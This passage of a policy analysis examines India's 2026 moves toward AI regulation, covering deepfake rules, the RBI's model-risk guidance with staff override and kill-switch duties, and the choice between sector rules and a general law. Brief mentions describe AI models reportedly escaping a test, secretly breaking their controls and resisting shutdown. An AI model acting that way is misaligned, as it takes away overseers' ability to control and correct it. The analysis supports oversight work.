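The age of the IT Act, which Vaishnaw gave as the reason in June, can't fully explain the government's change of position. The Act was already 25 years old in December 2025, when the government told Parliament that it could rely on existing laws. In October, Vaishnaw did not say what had prompted the change, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

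Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, fits the dates best. Indian ministers met the banks about it in April. In early June the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) told banks and other regulated firms to submit board-approved assessments of their defences against AI-driven cyberattacks by 30 June, as Nadkarni recounts in an earlier column. Krishnan said at a cybersecurity event that India might need a new law, and the ministry later blamed advanced models for the delay.

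The American order that shut down Anthropic's newer models became news two days after Vaishnaw's June interview, so it can't have started the change. The July disclosure that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and the September calls for a slowdown also came too late to have started it, but they may help explain why officials who thought in July that they might need a law were sure of it by October. *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a report in the Telugu daily Andhra Jyothy, opened with worldwide concern about models that secretly break their controls. The newspaper linked that concern to a law without attributing the link to the minister.

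Deepfakes are a weaker explanation because the government had already made rules for them in February, although Vaishnaw talked about them at length on 8 October. He may also have been thinking about the economy. In mid-October he warned of global turbulence from AI disruption, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Vaishnaw Warns Of Global Turbulence From AI Disruptions, Financial Risks* (2026).

### The harms Vaishnaw named

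Vaishnaw's list covers quite different problems. The first four rows below come from his 8 October speech, as reported in The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026), and the last comes from his 23 October remarks.

| Concern | Frontier risk or ordinary harm? | What a law might do |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Ordinary, since cheap tools can make them | Require labels and removal; punish fraud |
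| Cyberattacks | Both, since simple scams need no advanced model but finding unknown flaws in bank software may | Make banks fix flaws; make developers test models |
| Psychological disorders | Ordinary, and dependent on how companies design chatbots | Require safer design, especially for children |
| Lack of skills and people left behind | A matter of social policy | Very little without money for training and services |
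| Loss of human control | Both, from a clerk who can't overrule software to a model that resists shutdown | Give people a right to human review; require shutdown tests |

Most of the list is about harm to consumers, and the government could deal with much of it without regulating frontier models. Testing whether a model can hack a bank, for example, would not help a teenager who has become dependent on a chatbot.

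Vaishnaw also said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for these risks. This could mean that companies will pay for the damage they cause, or that they will write and enforce their own rules. An injured user would be much better off under the first, so the consultation paper needs to specify which he meant.

### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

India already has binding rules on deepfakes. On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended the IT rules of 2021 to cover what it calls synthetically generated information, meaning artificial audio and video. Platforms must label such content and use automated tools to check whether material is synthetic, according to Asianet Newsable's *India's technolegal AI regulation a global benchmark* (2026). If a court or authorised official flags AI-generated content, the platform must remove it within three hours.

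Some fakes need to be removed quickly. A false video released on the morning of an election, showing a candidate withdrawing, does most of its damage within hours. But three hours gives a platform very little time to work out whether a video is a fraud or a joke. The platform has good reason to remove anything doubtful, since it could lose its legal protection for leaving a fraud up but would annoy only one user by removing a joke.

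Vaishnaw says that three countries want frameworks like India's. Their interest does not show that the rules have reduced fraud. The rules also regulate what people see online, so they do not help when a model finds a flaw in a payment system without producing fake content.

### The Reserve Bank's guidance for lenders

Finance has India's most developed rules on AI models. They began with the FREE-AI committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). One member, Balaraman Ravindran, later chaired the committee behind the AI Governance Guidelines. RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (August 2025) made 26 recommendations, including that boards approve an AI policy, that firms tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and that the regulator be more lenient about low-risk uses. Lenders did not have to follow the recommendations.

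In June 2026 the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on the risks of models in general, explaining that weak oversight could cause financial, operational, compliance and reputational harm (RBI, 2026). It called for board-approved policies and an inventory of models (Reuters, *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks*, 2026). It also said that no AI model should operate unless the firm can shut it down immediately (Business Today, *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

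The final version came out on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) lists its main points, which apply to banks, other lenders and credit information companies. Suppose a small bank buys an American company's AI model to decide who gets a loan:

1. The bank rates the model's risk, considering how complex it is, how much the bank relies on it and what it could do to customers. It reviews the rating at least once a year.
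2. If the risk is high, the board's risk committee has to approve the model.
3. The bank arranges an independent check, even if the American company has already certified the model.
4. Staff must be able to overrule the model, suspend it or turn it off. The bank also has to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, and against the fatigue of checking many decisions.
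5. If the model wrongly refuses borrowers, the bank is responsible and can't pass the blame to its supplier.

Most of these duties are worded with "should", so it is unclear how strictly the Reserve Bank will enforce them. A bank that depends on its regulator's goodwill will probably comply, but a rejected borrower may find it harder to use the guidance in court. The Reserve Bank has said more AI-specific requirements may follow.

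If similar rules had covered Telangana's welfare department, officials would have had to check its ration-card software independently and watch for staff who trusted it too much. The lack of independent checks and the staff's excessive trust in the software were two of the main failures in Bismillah Bee's case.

### What each kind of law could reach

India could rely on sector regulators, pass a general law, or put duties only on frontier developers. It could also use what the government calls a techno-legal approach, which combines technical tools with law. The table compares what each option could do in four situations.

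| Situation | Sector rules | General law | Frontier duties | Techno-legal tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's AI wrongly refuses a loan | Strong | Possible | Little use | Can record how the decision was made |
| A state's software cancels a ration card | No independent regulator | Strong, if it binds the state | Little use | Can record how the decision was made |
| Someone fakes a video of a candidate | Partial | Possible | Little use | Can help identify the fake |
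| A criminal abroad uses AI to attack a bank | Can improve the bank's defences | Weak | Useful if the developer complies | Can find flaws first |

### Sector rules or a general law?

The best argument for sector rules is that the regulator already knows the industry and can inspect the firms. Ravindran's committee preferred this approach, and the Reserve Bank has shown that it can work quickly, finalising draft guidance in just over five months. MeitY went almost as long after Krishnan's July announcement without publishing a consultation paper.

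Courts have also dealt with some AI problems without a new law. On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside tribunal orders that relied on fake precedents generated by AI, and told the Bar Council of India to prepare disciplinary rules for lawyers who cite them. But the parties in that case had lawyers and a court already hearing their dispute, and many people harmed by software have neither.

Sector rules are weak in welfare and policing because no regulator equivalent to the Reserve Bank supervises a welfare office or a police force. Chiranjib Sen has proposed binding rules for high-stakes AI products, with certification by MeitY. A general law of this kind could give a family that lost its grain ration the right to an explanation, a deadline and a human decision. It would have to bind the government, which the data protection law largely fails to do.

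A general law could also settle questions that the IT Act leaves open. In Parliament's 2026 monsoon session, the MP Manish Tewari asked whether AI chatbots count as intermediaries, which the Act protects from liability for what users post. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the service and what the AI does. That may be a correct reading of the Act, but someone harmed by a chatbot's own words would still have little idea whom to sue.

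The main difficulty is defining AI. A law limited to systems that learn from data could miss the simple rules that flagged voters in West Bengal, while a law that covered all automated decisions would also apply to many office spreadsheets. A law would probably be better if it applied to particular decisions, such as removing someone's vote or benefit, rather than to particular types of software.

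The government could do some of this without Parliament. Vaishnaw plans to let only approved companies bid to supply AI to government departments. MeitY could require those companies to allow independent audits and to let officials overrule their software. This would be timely because ministries have suggested about 762 uses for AI since the February summit. But a purchasing condition would give citizens no enforceable right, and a later minister could quietly drop it.

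Some MPs prefer narrower laws. Three of them put forward bills on children's safety online in the same session:

- Baijayant Panda's would require a parent's permission before a child under 13 could open a social media or gaming account.
- Tewari's would make platforms anticipate risks to children and reduce them through design.
- Kartikeya Sharma's would set protective defaults for younger users and restrict their access to social media at night.

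None of these proposals is a general AI law, and Nadkarni doesn't expect Parliament to take up any of them. Tewari's approach would suit chatbots best, because psychological harm often comes from how a product keeps people talking rather than from any single message a platform could remove.

### Duties only for frontier developers

Ajay Kumar's proposal for capability thresholds is closest to a law for frontier developers. It largely addresses the worry about start-ups, because companies with less capable models could be exempt. For example, if the threshold were the ability to find serious flaws in well-protected software, a company making a crop-advice chatbot would have no obligations. Mithun MK's proposal for inspectors inside the leading companies would also need the agreement of the companies' home governments.

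The strongest objection to an AI law is that it might reduce India's access to the models without making the country safer. CERT-In waited seven months for access to Mythos. If Anthropic had also needed an Indian licence, the wait could have been longer, and attackers with other models would have gone ahead in the meantime. India also has few people who can test a frontier model, and its AI Safety Institute can't compel a company to provide one for testing.

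India could accept tests that a competent foreign institute has already done and add its own only for Indian languages and systems. It could also exempt defensive use by bodies such as CERT-In. A law with these features would place little burden on India, though it would mainly give the country information about dangerous models rather than control over whether companies build them.

### Can technical tools replace legal duties?

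Vaishnaw has long argued that AI can't be regulated "simply by passing a law" (NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025)). In January 2026 he described an alternative that combines legislation with home-grown tools that create safeguards courts will accept (Patel's *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (2026)). He contrasts this approach with that of places that expect a law to ensure safety, and points to India's network of research institutions (Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*).

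He is right that a ban on unlabelled deepfakes is hard to enforce if nobody can identify a deepfake. But detection tools make mistakes, and even a low error rate produces many when platforms check every video. Suppose 1 per cent of a million videos are fake and a detector correctly classifies 99 per cent of both real and fake ones. It would catch 9,900 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 9,900 genuine videos, so half of its flags would be wrong. Someone would still have to decide what happens to the flagged videos and hear appeals.

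The tools for frontier risk are even less developed. A developer can test whether a model will help with a known type of cyberattack, but no test can yet guarantee that the model will behave safely in every situation. The techno-legal approach is therefore a sensible way to carry out a law, but India would still need to decide who is responsible when the tools fail.

### Could a safety law become a speech law?

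Many critics of the 2024 advisory suspected that ministers wanted to control what chatbots said about politicians. Vaishnaw's October speech gives them some reason to keep worrying. He complained that deepfakes set "a totally wrong narrative" and mislead people. A fake video is a reasonable target for the law, but "wrong narrative" could also describe a newspaper's criticism of a minister.

Recent court orders show how close harmful deepfakes can come to legitimate criticism and satire. In August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes and other AI-generated material that falsely linked a minister, Nitin Gadkari, and his family to wrongdoing over an ethanol programme. It is reasonable to remove such falsehoods, but people also use AI to illustrate real allegations and to make satire, which a politician may find just as unwelcome. When the MP Raghav Chadha brought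 a similar case in Delhi, the court ordered the removal of five specific posts. Orders like this put less legitimate speech at risk than a general duty to remove falsehoods would.

Another concern is informal pressure from the government. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames in June 2026, MeitY asked it to delay the Indian launch and gave it three days to explain why the feature should not lead to regulatory action. The ministry was worried about impersonation and fraud, which are serious problems in India, but Nadkarni reports that the episode raised questions about whether platform liability rules were becoming a way to approve products before launch. The government could use an AI safety law in the same way if the law left "safety" undefined.

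The simplest protection would be to keep deepfakes out of any law on dangerous models, since tests for hacking ability need not involve anyone's political opinions. Separate rules on content could require officials to give written reasons, tell the person who posted the material and allow a quick appeal to someone outside the ministry. Platforms could still hide a likely fake for a few hours in the meantime. Victims shouldn't always have to go to court first, and the Bombay judges themselves asked why platforms had no effective process for clear abuse.

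### Enforcement against foreign developers

India has the most leverage over foreign companies that want to do business there. OpenAI and Anthropic both want Indian customers, so neither would lightly ignore an Indian law. Banks can add to this leverage through their contracts. The Reserve Bank's June draft would have required banks to obtain technical documents and audit rights from AI suppliers, for themselves and for the regulator. A bank whose supplier disclosed too little would have had to reduce the risk, for example by restricting its use of the model, according to DSCI's *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), a summary from an industry body for data protection.

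The government can also restrict software through app stores. In July it asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps that people had misused to remotely shut down battery-powered vehicles, including e-rickshaws. This works with ordinary users because they mostly get their software from these stores.

It works much less well when a company has no Indian business to lose. Krishnan admits that many providers of virtual private networks, which hide where an internet user is, serve Indians from abroad without registering in India. AI models that anyone can download are even harder to control. A Chinese laboratory with no Indian office could ignore a fine, and a criminal in a third country could use the laboratory's model to attack an Indian bank.

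An Indian law would therefore have the most effect on how banks, platforms and public offices in India use AI, wherever the model comes from. India needs other governments' cooperation to influence how foreign companies build their models. Vaishnaw seemed to accept this on 23 October, when he urged the countries with the three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI.
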